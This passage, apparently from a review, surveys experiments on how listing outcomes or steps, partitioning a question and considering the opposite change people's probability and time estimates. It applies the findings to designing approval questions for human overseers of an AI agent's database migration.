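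This is the only one of their four problems in which they compared answers with real outcomes. It shows an error but doesn't test a way to correct it, because no group of physicians saw all four outcomes together. Seeing them together would probably have lowered the estimates, as was needed here, but the physicians might still have distributed the probability badly among the four.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people simply overestimate whatever a question asks about, which would mean that lists have little to do with the excess. They gave the heart attack case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. There was no excess with only two possibilities, as support theory implies.

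The same students' result helps answer another objection, that asking about a particular outcome hints that it is likely. A doctor asked about death within a year may suppose that the questioner has a reason for asking. If such hints explained the results, both halves of the class should have overestimated what they were asked about, and they didn't. The physicians in Tel Aviv also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, which should have weakened any hint.

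The objection is stronger against Redelmeier and colleagues' last problem, which concerned a decision. They described a journalist with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 students, and asked whether to order a CAT scan of the head. One version of the case ended with the statement that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other named sinusitis and four diagnoses that were more alarming, among them a subdural haematoma (bleeding around the brain). With the short version, 20% of students recommended the scan, compared with 32% with the long one. A student could reasonably read the longer sentence as a colleague's opinion about what was worth ruling out, and the two-sided test with the heart attack case doesn't exclude that explanation. We also can't tell whether the extra scans were justified, since some patients would gain an early diagnosis and the rest would have an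 unnecessary test.

An approval question for an AI agent has the same structure. If the question mentions data loss and four other disasters, more overseers will presumably ask for a backup or a rehearsal before they approve the plan. The company may want this, but it would need to count delayed migrations as well as prevented failures.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, rather than one specific diagnosis with an unspecified remainder. The advice is sensible for consistency, but it leaves open how finely to divide the remainder, and that choice matters a good deal.

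### The lost hunter

In all these studies, the experimenters decided which side of the question to unpack. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) compared the two sides directly, using a decision that rescue teams regularly face. When someone goes missing in a forest, planners draw a boundary around a search area, divide it into segments, and estimate the chance that the person is in each one. They also estimate the chance that the person has left the area, a possibility they call the "rest of the world". Teams search the most probable segments first.

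Hill recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference. They had planned about 26 searches each on average, with a range of 1 to 200. He showed each of them a map of a wooded area in Nova Scotia where a fictional deer hunter had disappeared. Water surrounded most of the search area, and there were only a few ways out. The men first judged how likely the hunter was to be inside or outside the search area. Half of them then gave a probability for each of five segments of the area, while the other half did so for five places where the hunter could have crossed the boundary. Finally, everyone judged the overall chances again.

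| What the planners went through | Chance outside, first answer | Total for the five parts | Chance outside, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five segments inside the area | 16% | 107% inside | 14% |
| Five ways out of the area | 19% | 72% outside | 22% |

Each group shifted its estimates towards the possibility it had examined in detail, and the difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = 0.038). The difference was fairly small and came from the 11 of 32 planners who raised their estimate of the possibility they had unpacked. In so small a sample, a few different answers could have made the difference non-significant.

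Planners who went through the exits one by one gave them probabilities that add up to 72%, yet when Hill asked again about leaving the area as a whole, their average answer was 22%. Perhaps they realised that their separate probabilities could not all be right. They had also given a first answer a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to stay close to it. An overseer who reads a checklist before giving any probability has no earlier answer to stay close to, so a list might affect them more than it affected Hill's planners.

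Experience did not obviously protect planners from the effect of a form's layout. The effect appeared in 8 of the 16 more experienced planners and 3 of the 16 less experienced ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. This fits poorly with the fault-tree finding that knowledgeable people were less biased, but the two tasks differ. A missing branch tests whether people can think of possibilities themselves, while Hill's planners had every possibility pointed out to them on a map.

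Small shifts matter in a search because planners carry them forward. When a team searches the area and finds nothing, the planners update their estimates with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If P is the chance that the person is outside, and a search would find someone inside with probability d, the new chance is

P / (1 − d(1 − P))

Suppose a planner initially puts the chance that the hunter is outside the boundary at 17%, the average across both groups. If going through the segments lowers this estimate to 15%, and a search with a 70% chance of finding the hunter if he is inside then fails, the chance that he is outside rises to 0.15 / 0.405, or 37%. If going through the exits had instead raised the estimate to 20%, the same failed search would take it to 0.20 / 0.44, or 45%, and the planner would send people beyond the boundary sooner.

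Whether that is good depends on where the hunter is. Hill writes that the most common reason for not finding a lost person in reasonable time is that the person had left the search area and planners extended the search too late. He suggests that planners could consider the ways the person might have left the area before they turn to the segments within it. But searchers often walk past someone inside the area, and finding small children and people with dementia can take an almost exhaustive search, so planners who look outside too early may abandon someone still inside. Hill also considers having half the planners unpack the possibilities inside the area and the other half those outside.

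Because the hunter was fictional, there was no correct answer, and Hill told the planners so. The study therefore can't show which order leads to better searches, but it does show that the standard practice of dividing up only the search area is not neutral. Search-planning software can rescale the planners' figures to add up to 100%, but this doesn't undo a shift that came from unpacking one side. An agent's migration plan has much the same problem. It usually breaks success into steps, from copying the records to switching over the traffic, but leaves failure as a single word. An overseer who reads it is like a planner who has considered each segment of the search area but none of the ways the hunter could have left it.

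### Lists that lower the estimate

Every list so far has raised the judged probability of the possibility it described, but the atypical examples that Sloman and colleagues tested lowered it. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from "a disease". Naming England and France, however, made no difference to how likely people thought a businessman was to do business with a European country.

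Most people die of diseases, so a lower estimate on the disease question is almost certainly less accurate. All three diseases on the list are real and serious, and none is especially rare. A designer could easily write a similar migration checklist, with real failures that happen to be less common ones.

In an earlier experiment, Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States descriptions such as that of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets", while others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across the descriptions, the average judgment was 56% without an example and 57% with a typical example, such as tarantulas. With an atypical example, such as horses, it was 45%, more than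 11 points lower than without an example.

The drop was consistent across students but less so across descriptions, and only seven descriptions were usable, so some unlikely examples may lower estimates much more than others. Sarah is fictional, so nobody can say whether 56% or 45% was more accurate. But mentioning horses didn't narrow the pets question, so people had no reason to give a lower estimate, and the result is hard to defend as good judgment even without a correct answer.

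Examples can distort probability judgments even when they are not unlikely. In the later experiments on diversity, Hadjichristidis and colleagues matched their lists for how typical and how probable the examples were, and varied only how similar the examples were to each other. People judged the chance that a randomly chosen person would go on holiday to "Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country", or to "Portugal, Ireland, Austria, or some other European country". They answered twelve such questions on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

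In the three experiments that used this scale, the more diverse lists raised the average by about half a step, or 5 to 6 percentage points. The diverse version had the higher average on nine of the twelve questions in the pilot, which had 86 participants, and on ten of the twelve in the next experiment, which had 131. The effect appeared again among 494 people who answered only one question each, which makes it one of the better-replicated findings in this area, though not a large one.

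The pilot also included a group of 30 who saw no examples. Their average was higher than that of the group shown similar examples and lower than that of the group shown diverse ones. The group was too small to establish that a list of similar examples is worse than no list, but the result is a reason for caution about a checklist that contains only three ways a disk can fail.

Only the lottery experiment had a definite correct answer, because a player with half the tickets has a 50% chance of winning, whichever tickets the question mentions. But participants answered on a six-point scale from "not at all probable" to "very probable", and no point on it clearly means 50%. The two groups gave different answers to the same question, so they can't both have been right, but we can't tell which was closer.

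### The pull towards equal shares

People who have little idea how likely several outcomes are tend to give each about the same probability. With n outcomes, each starts at 1/n, which psychologists call the ignorance prior. People's answers therefore depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed that a question's grammar can implicitly suggest how to divide the possibilities. People judging the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" tend to think of two possibilities, that it will be or it won't, and start near 1/2. People judging the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", which is the same event, tend to think of seven days and start near 1/7. Without a weather forecast, a sensible answer is close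 to 1/7, so the wording that suggests more possibilities leads to the better judgment here.

With questions of this kind, 49% of the 53 people who saw the many-way wording answered exactly 1/n, compared with 19% of the 41 people who saw the two-way wording. Fox and Rottenstreich then tested a case where the many-way division should push answers up, by asking about a group of outcomes that made up more than half of the possibilities. The average answer was 72% with the many-way wording and 61% with the two-way wording, so it is unlikely that the many-way wording simply makes people more cautious.

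Information about the case did not remove the effect. Among people who had read an excerpt from a job candidate's letter of recommendation, the median estimate of the candidate's chance of success was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the many-way wording. The groups were small (32 and 41 people), and the question had no correct answer. But an overseer assessing a migration plan is in much the same position, with some relevant information and no record of how such cases usually turn out.

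Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most of the judgment questions, including the one about the job candidate, but it was generally weaker. Espinosa (2025), who assessed the replication for a scientific review platform, notes in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* that seven of its eleven effect sizes were in the same direction as the originals but smaller, and two could not be distinguished from zero. Fox and Rottenstreich had also reported that 23% of people took a risky bet when its wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% when it suggested many, but Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for this effect on choices. Partition dependence is therefore fairly well established for stated probabilities, but much less so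 for decisions such as whether to approve a plan.

People who set probabilities for a living have the same problem, because analysts often begin by listing the events to be judged. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that a person typically starts from equal probabilities for the listed events, then adjusts them in the light of what they know, but not far enough. One simple way to write this for the migration is

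judged probability of success = λ × (m/n) + (1 − λ) × q

Here n is the number of outcomes on the list, and m is the number of them that count as success. The probability the overseer would give on the evidence alone is q, and λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares, from 0 for no pull to 1 for an overseer who has no idea which outcome is more likely. Suppose q is 80% and λ is 0.3.

| Outcomes the question lists | Equal share for success | Judged probability of success |
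|---|---|---|
| Succeeds; fails | 1/2 | 71% |
| Succeeds; loses data; causes an outage; overruns; fails in another way | 1/5 | 62% |
| Finishes early; finishes on time; finishes just before opening; loses data; fails in another way | 3/5 | 74% |

With two outcomes, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71. With one success and four failures, it is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. The estimate falls by 9 points although the overseer has not thought about data loss. For an overseer with no idea, λ is 1 and the estimate would drop from 50% to 20%. The last row also has five outcomes, but three of them are kinds of success, and the estimate rises. A designer who wanted a plan approved could therefore get a more favourable answer by splitting success into several outcomes, and the question would look as thorough as one that split failure.

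Whether the lower figure is more accurate depends on how many such migrations succeed, but the pull towards equal shares also brings the estimates for good and bad plans closer together. If the evidence alone would lead an overseer to give one plan 90% and another 50%, the answers under the formula will be 28 points apart instead of 40, however many outcomes the question lists. Only the content of the listed outcomes could widen that gap, by drawing attention to a flaw in the second plan.

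Equal shares can account for part of the doctors' estimates for the actress in Redelmeier and colleagues' study. The doctors judged either three options or six, so an equal share was 33% or 17%, close to their estimates of 31% and 16% for gastroenteritis. But on the short list they gave "none of the above" 50% and ectopic pregnancy much less than a third. They were clearly using their medical knowledge as well, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the number of options.

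Letting people express doubt doesn't solve the problem either. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the number of possibilities still influenced people who gave a lower and an upper probability, even though someone who knows nothing about, say, five outcomes could honestly answer "between 0% and 100%" for each.

What the items say evidently matters as well as how many there are. When Sloman and colleagues lengthened a description, the estimate fell, although extra items on that side should have raised it if only their number mattered. Hadjichristidis and colleagues compared lists of equal length and found that the diverse ones produced higher estimates.

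To measure how much of a checklist's effect comes from its content, an experimenter needs a control list that divides failure into the same number of parts without suggesting any causes. The control could divide failure by time: the migration fails before midnight, between midnight and two, between two and four, or later. If this list lowers overseers' confidence as much as a list of real failure modes does, the overseers are responding to the number of options rather than to the specific failures listed.

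## Experiments that unpack the steps and consequences of plans

An overseer who judges whether a plan will succeed also has to judge how long it will take. For example, a migration that starts at midnight and takes nine hours fails if the office opens at eight. People often underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks took longer in the past, a tendency called the planning fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky, who described it in 1979, thought it arises because people imagine the task step by step and pay too little attention to how such tasks usually go.

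Prompting people to think of more steps, or of more things that could go wrong, is only worthwhile if it leads to more accurate estimates or better decisions. People may list more reasons without changing their estimate, or change it without making it more accurate. Timing a task would show whether an estimate of its duration was accurate, but in many of the experiments people only imagined doing the task.

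It is also unclear how far the planning fallacy applies to overseers. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. An overseer judges someone else's work, so their estimates may already be about right, and a prompt that lengthened them would make them less accurate. But an agent's plan is the kind of step-by-step story that makes people optimistic about their own tasks.

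### Listing the steps

Kruger and Evans argued in 2004 that people underestimate durations partly because they don't think of all the parts of a task. They asked some people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping, and had others list everyone they were buying for before answering. The people who made lists gave longer estimates overall. Kruger and Evans found the same with getting ready for a date, preparing food and formatting a document.

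The date was imaginary, so there was no real duration to compare with the estimates. People did carry out the formatting and food tasks, and Xiao (2025) notes in *Essays on the Consumer Journey of Goal Planning and Goal Pursuit* that listing the parts of these tasks lengthened people's estimates but had no effect on how long they took. The longer estimates were therefore more accurate. Listing the parts helped when the document needed four kinds of formatting change, but not when it needed only two.

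These experiments can't show whether listing corrects mistakes or simply makes every estimate longer, because people's estimates were always too low to begin with. Peetz and colleagues separated the two possibilities in their studies of spending. In the last study, some students predicted their spending for the coming week, which people usually underestimate, and others predicted it for a single event such as a dinner, which people usually get about right. Without a list, students' predictions were 25% too low for the week and 6% too low for the event. When students first listed their expenses, their predictions were almost exactly right for the week but 31% too high for the event.

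The lists did not help distinguish big spenders from small ones either. In a study of weekend spending, the correlation between predicted and actual spending was 0.80 without a list and 0.19 with one. That study had only 43 participants, and the drop was much smaller or absent in the other three, but none of the four gives good evidence of an improvement. In the study of weekly spending, people bought only about half of the items they had listed.

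Later tests of listing have had mixed results. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, randomly assigned workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to one of two surveys, one of which unpacked a to-do list. The workers did unpack the list, but Huang found no significant reduction in the planning fallacy. One null result is weak evidence that there is no effect, but Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, cite two papers from 1997 in which similar strategies also failed. They also cite a 2008 paper in which people set aside more time for a task after dividing it into segments.

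Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks. Across five studies, Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* found that unpacking had less effect on estimates for tasks in the distant future, apparently because people think of their steps more abstractly. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty (uncertainty due to chance), but had not yet compared the estimates with real completion times. An overseer who believes the agent's code already determines how the night will go might respond less to a list of steps than one who thinks the outcome depends on luck.

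### Which steps the question names

The people in Kruger and Evans's experiments wrote their own lists, but a designer who adds steps to an approval question chooses them for the overseer, and that choice can raise or lower estimates. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, predicted this from the narrow interpretation conjecture, which holds that people who read a list think mainly of what is on it. They expected typical steps to make no difference and the effect of atypical steps to depend on which ones the question named.

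The researchers first asked 152 students in Italy to estimate how long it would take to format a dictionary entry in a word processor. For some students, the question mentioned "adding italics and boldface, among other things", which people consider quick. For others, it mentioned adding special phonetic characters, which people consider slow. A third group saw no examples. All three groups saw the same unformatted text and finished page, so the examples added no information about the work.

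In the next experiment, 101 students imagined that they had just come back from jogging at noon and had a date at seven. One group's question included a step from the very start of getting ready, taking off their shoes and jogging clothes, while another's included a step from the very end, putting on the clothes and shoes they had selected. Students rarely thought of either as a separate step without being prompted. Another experiment, with 125 students, used the closest typical steps, taking a shower and getting dressed.

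| Steps named in the question | Quick or late steps | No steps | Slow or early steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting: quick or slow steps | 6.3 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Date: atypical late or early steps | 49 minutes | 58 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Date: typical late or early steps | 58 minutes | 49 minutes | 65 minutes |

The formatting averages allow for differences in computer skills, and the other averages give men and women equal weight, although most of the students were women.

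The strongest evidence that examples can lower an estimate comes from the formatting task, where the group that read about italics gave significantly shorter estimates than the group that read no examples. The group that read about phonetic characters did not give reliably longer estimates than the group with no examples. In the first date experiment, the three averages rose in the predicted order, but only the early-step and late-step groups differed significantly from each other.

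The difference between early and late steps is hard to explain by how long those steps take, because students who mentioned undressing allowed about four minutes for it, while the two groups' estimates differed by 26 minutes. Hadjichristidis and colleagues propose that people estimate a duration by running through the task in their minds, viewing it from the step that was named. Earlier research suggests that people imagine future events more thoroughly than past ones, even when all the events are hypothetical. Someone who starts from undressing has nearly the whole task ahead of them, so they would picture it more fully than someone who starts from putting on their chosen clothes, when nearly all of it is behind them.

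Students also listed the activities they had thought of and the time each would take. Those who read about the late step listed more activities than those who read no examples (4.6 on average, compared with 3.7), so they had not forgotten the earlier steps, but they allowed less time for each activity (8.7 minutes, compared with 12.9). This fits the proposed mechanism well. The results for the early step are less clear. Students who read about it allowed 13.6 minutes for each activity, barely more than those who read no examples. Their estimates were longer mainly because they listed more activities (5.8 on average), one of which the question itself had supplied.

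In a follow-up experiment, 67 people at a British university rated from 1 to 11 how much they had pictured or thought through what they needed to do. People who read about the early step averaged 7.3, and those who read about the late step averaged 5.6. The two groups did not differ in how close they felt to the end of the task, which counts against the idea that the late step simply makes people feel nearly finished. But people can't always report accurately how they reached an estimate, and they gave these ratings of their thinking only after making the estimate.

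The claim that typical steps have no effect is the weakest of the three. The differences in that experiment were not significant, but the average estimate was 16 minutes longer with a typical early step than with no step, close to the 17-minute difference for an atypical early step. The average also rose with a typical late step, whereas it fell with an atypical one. With about 40 students in each group and widely varying estimates, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

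None of these students went on to do the task, so nobody knows which wording gave the most accurate estimates. Naming slow or early steps might help, but only if the people answering are underestimating the duration, as people usually do.

### Dividing up the workload

Kruger and Evans unpacked a task into different kinds of work. A plan can also divide a large amount of similar work into groups, which seems to make the work look smaller. Xiao asked 399 people how long it would take to format 9, 15 or 30 dictionary entries about bones. Half of them saw the same entries in three equal groups: arms and hands, legs and feet, and torso. For 30 entries, the typical estimate was about 62 minutes without the groups and 43 minutes with them. People didn't do the formatting, so the longer estimate wasn't necessarily more accurate.

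Another of Xiao's experiments did compare plans with behaviour. About 200 people said how many small counting tasks, up to 30, they would do for ten cents each. Some gave one number, and others gave separate numbers for counting red, blue and green dots. Among those who planned to do any, the average was 18 tasks for people who gave one number and 24 for people who gave three. They were then free to do as many tasks as they liked, and both groups completed between nine and ten on average.

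In another experiment, Xiao told some people how many minutes the tasks they had entered would take. This reduced the effect of the separate boxes from about 29 extra tasks to 12. An agent might similarly describe a migration as moving customers, invoices and logs, each of which might look manageable. If overseers respond as Xiao's participants did, the plan should also show the total time, preferably based on a trial run.

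### Obstacles and imagined failures

Steps describe how a plan is supposed to go, so a designer might get further by asking directly about obstacles, but people often fail to use the obstacles they think of. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000), Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues had people describe how a task might go badly and found that they disregarded these scenarios when predicting their finish times. According to Wiese and colleagues, some other studies found that prompts about obstacles led people to predict that their own tasks would take longer, while others found no effect.

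Wiese and colleagues suggest that people who want to finish quickly find reasons to dismiss obstacles. People who imagine their own task from an outside observer's point of view seem more willing to take obstacles into account. This is encouraging for overseers, who already see the plan from outside. But an overseer who has approved dozens of requests that day and wants to finish also has a reason to decide that the obstacles won't matter.

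In a premortem, people imagine that the plan has already failed and then explain why, which is meant to make failure harder to dismiss. Consider-the-opposite prompts are similar in that they ask for reasons why one's current judgment might be wrong, but a premortem takes the failure as given. The evidence for premortems comes partly from experiments that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989, in which people wrote longer explanations of an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. Certainty seemed to matter more than whether the event was in the past or the future, so a premortem may work mainly by telling people that the plan failed, and asking them to imagine being in the future may add little.

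A longer explanation is not necessarily correct. An overseer could write a page of reasons for a failed migration and still miss the billing system. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and reported that a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing its strengths and weaknesses. This is evidence that the premortem changed people's judgment, but there was no real outcome to show whether the plan deserved less confidence.

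A better test would give overseers a mix of successful and failed plans, without telling them which were which, and measure whether a premortem lowered their confidence more in the failed plans. The test could also measure how often the reasons overseers gave included the actual cause of a failure.

### Planning backwards

Project managers sometimes recommend backward planning, which starts from the finished task and works back through the steps to the present. In four experiments, Wiese and colleagues compared it with forward planning and with planning in no specified direction. The tasks were an imaginary date, an imaginary school essay and, in the last two experiments, real projects with deadlines. In all four, backward planners predicted that they would finish later.

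Only the last experiment recorded when people finished their projects. Of 187 people recruited online, 161 answered a second survey two weeks later, and 125 of these had finished.

| How people planned | Predicted finish, days before the deadline | Actual finish, days before the deadline | Over-optimism, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 2.82 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
| Forwards | 3.91 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
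| No specified direction | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 |

Backward planners' predictions were significantly less biased. Forward planners were still almost two days too optimistic, even though they had also written out the steps of their plans, a task similar to Kruger and Evans's unpacking.

Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning removed the bias by leading people to predict later finishing times, because actual finishing times did not differ significantly between the groups. The averages suggest this is only part of the explanation. Compared with people given no instruction about direction, backward planners predicted finishing only 0.18 days later but finished 0.85 days earlier. When the two comparison groups are combined, about half of the reduction in bias comes from earlier finishes. These could be due to chance, or backward planning may have helped people get on with the work.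 An overseer can't make an agent work faster by thinking through its plan backwards, so the gain for overseers is probably smaller.

The analysis also leaves out the 36 people who answered the second survey but had not finished their projects, although all had chosen ones due within two weeks. Their predictions were presumably among the most optimistic. We can't tell whether backward planning would have helped them.

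It is also unclear why backward planning changes predictions. In the first experiment, backward planners listed more steps and expected more obstacles. In the last, neither difference was significant, but backward planners still predicted later finishes. Wiese and colleagues combined the four experiments and concluded that backward planning increases both the steps listed and the obstacles expected. However, the figures they give for the first and last experiments are almost identical on every measure, which looks like a copying error. The separate results are safer to rely on, and they show that a prediction can change even when people don't list any more reasons for it.

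People in the last experiment predicted 17.4 hours of work on average and did 17.3, but finished about a day later than they had predicted. They misjudged the time lost to other things, such as interruptions, competing demands and procrastination. An AI agent that runs through the night does not procrastinate, but it may still have to wait for a locked file, a slow network or a person's permission. A question about delays might therefore help an overseer more than another question about the steps.

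### From a better list to a better decision

Even an accurate forecast won't help an overseer who has forgotten what the company wants from the migration. In a 2008 study, Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, such as business students' choice of an internship, and then to mark the relevant objectives on a longer list. People had left out nearly half of the objectives they marked as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had listed.

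Some people may have ticked an objective because it sounded sensible, even though they wouldn't have missed it if it had been left off the list. Their importance ratings are evidence against this but don't rule it out, because a list can also make an objective seem important. A stricter test would be whether people who see the list are happier with their choices a year later than people who don't.

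For the migration, an overseer might think of keeping the data intact and finishing by eight, but forget that the company also wants to be able to undo the change. Asking them how likely the plan is to succeed won't remind them, since the plan can meet both of their criteria and still be impossible to reverse. The designer would have to ask the overseer what the company wants before asking whether the plan will achieve it.

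People may also see a consequence more clearly without changing what they do. In a 2026 study of travel, unpacking raised people's estimates of CO2 emissions but had no direct effect on their willingness to switch to another form of transport. The higher estimates might still affect willingness indirectly, but measuring only the estimates would overstate the prompt's effect. Similarly, an overseer could raise their estimate of the risk from 5% to 10% and still approve the migration, which might be reasonable if the old server is about to fail.

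Unpacking can sometimes change a choice directly, though not always for a good reason. Xiao offered 301 people a hypothetical choice between 30 dot-counting tasks and 30 message-encrypting tasks for the same pay. Dot-counting was chosen by 16% of people when it was described as "30 dot-counting tasks" and by 26% when it was described as 10 red, 10 blue and 10 green ones. The work was the same, so the extra detail gave people no reason to choose differently. An overseer comparing two plans might similarly prefer one because its author divided it into more groups.

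### Naming the steps of the migration

These experiments didn't involve overseeing an AI agent, so applying them to the migration is an inference. Suppose the agent will back up the old database, copy the records, rebuild the indexes that make searches fast, switch the traffic over and run some final checks. The approval form asks, "How long will it take to run the final checks and do everything else the migration requires?" The designer may have mentioned the checks to encourage care, but mentioning them could lead the overseer to underestimate the time. The checks are quick and come last, and both features were associated with shorter estimates in the experiments by Hadjichristidis and colleagues.

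Suppose that the overseer would answer seven hours if the question named no steps, and that the percentages from the first date experiment apply. Naming the final checks would shorten the estimate to about 5.9 hours, and naming the backup would lengthen it to about 9. If the migration starts at midnight and the office opens at eight, the overseer would expect it to finish about two hours before opening in the first case and about an hour after opening in the second. Real overseers may shift their estimates much less, particularly engineers who would have thought of the checks and the backup anyway.

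Naming only the final checks could also make the plan look safer. A shorter estimate makes an overrun seem less likely, and an overseer who pictures the copying only briefly may not notice how it could go wrong. The second effect is more speculative, because the experiments on early and late steps measured durations, not judgments of risk.

If overseers do underestimate durations, the designer should name slow steps they tend to overlook, such as rebuilding the indexes, and include early steps as well as late ones. If their estimates are already about right, the same list will make them too pessimistic, as the lists of expenses did for the students predicting their spending on a single event. Before choosing the steps, the designer therefore needs to know how long past migrations took.

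Those records may be more useful than the list. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of the planning fallacy implies that people should look at how similar tasks went, and Buehler and colleagues found that people's predictions were no longer biased when a prompt led them to base them on past experience. The form could show how long the last twenty migrations of a similar size took, followed by a question about what might make this one different. That works only if there have been similar migrations, and a company is likely to have the fewest when it tries something new.

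## Experiments that ask people to consider the opposite or another outcome

Unlike a checklist, a consider-the-opposite prompt suits any plan, because the overseer supplies the content. The designer of an approval form could ask, "What is the best reason to think this migration will fail?" without knowing anything about databases. Some experiments on these prompts used questions with correct answers, so they can show whether people's judgments improved. The results are fairly encouraging, but one series of experiments suggests that asking for too many reasons can make people surer of what they already believed.

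### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave 73 people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, people chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7. The table shows the results for the 68 people who used the probability scale properly.

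| Measure | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 |

People's stated probabilities on the ordinary questions scored hardly better than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. Listing reasons improved the score significantly. Overconfidence fell mostly because people answered more questions correctly, though that increase could be due to chance. Everyone answered the ordinary questions first, so practice might also have helped. But in a second experiment, people's calibration did not improve steadily from one set of questions to the next, which counts against practice.

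The second experiment tested which kind of reason matters. Two hundred people chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Koriat and colleagues measured calibration as the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the share of answers that were correct, so lower is better. Calibration improved from 0.015 to 0.009 with contradicting reasons, a statistically significant change. It barely changed with supporting reasons (0.020 to 0.018), presumably because people think of those anyway.

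The group that wrote one reason of each kind improved from 0.012 to 0.006. The change was not significant, and Koriat and colleagues treat it as a failure, but the contradicting group's score fell by the same amount. The experiment therefore doesn't show that asking only for objections works better than asking for both sides. Two other findings suggest that it might. Calibration did not improve among another 44 people who wrote one reason for each answer before choosing, and many of the objections in the group that wrote both kinds merely qualified the supporting reason. An overseer who has to give a reason on each side might similarly write that the plan includes a backup, and then object only that the backup may be slow, which is a weak argument against the plan.

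More troublingly, people's confidence in the first experiment had practically no correlation with the strength of the reasons they listed against their chosen answer. It did rise with the strength of the first reason they gave for that answer, with a correlation of 0.66. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections lowers confidence in general, but that people still use the supporting evidence to decide how confident to be about a particular question.

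If overseers do the same, the prompt will lower their confidence in both sound and unsound migration plans without helping them tell the two apart. In the first experiment, participants did seem to get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Why a specific task can work where a warning fails

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested whether telling people to be objective helps as much as asking them to consider the opposite. The first of its two experiments looked at how people assess new evidence on a social issue, and the second at how they test an impression of someone's personality. In the first, students with firm views on capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves whether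 they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. The same was true when the materials made the opposite possibility more noticeable without telling anyone to consider it. A wish to please the experimenters is unlikely to explain this, because the instruction to be fair made what the experimenters wanted more obvious.

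Earlier research had found much the same for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) gives the example of a voter who thought in summer 2008 that Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of winning the presidency, then decided after the election that the chance had been at least 80% all along. According to Koriat and colleagues, Fischhoff found in 1977 that neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it. But the bias fell a great deal when people briefly wrote down how they would have explained an outcome that did not occur.

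Warning people that they may be biased doesn't show them what they have overlooked. An overseer who tries to be fair will still weigh whatever comes to mind, which is mostly the plan's merits if they have just read the agent's plan. A specific task, such as considering the opposite outcome, gives them a reason to look beyond those merits.

Research on anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, supports this explanation. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeifer, 2000) proposes that a number makes people think of facts that fit it. In a realistic setting, experts listed arguments against a number before giving their own estimates, and this reduced the number's effect on their estimates. An agent that gives its own plan a 95% chance of success creates such an anchor. The overseer could answer the question "Why might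 95% be too high?" before stating a probability.

### Explaining a different outcome

It is easy to ask for an objection when there are only two possibilities, but a migration can go wrong in many ways, so the opposite of success is less obvious. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether considering another outcome works as well as considering the opposite. They built on the finding that people who explain how something might happen then judge it more likely, even though they know the exercise is hypothetical. An agent's plan may have a similar effect because it in effect explains how the migration will succeed, although the overseer only reads the explanation instead of writing it.

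In one experiment, Hirt and Markman asked 115 baseball fans about a division of seven teams early in the 1993 season. Most of the fans began by explaining how the Montreal Expos might finish first. Some of them then explained how another team might.

| Victories people explained | Judged chance that the Expos would finish first |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
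| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

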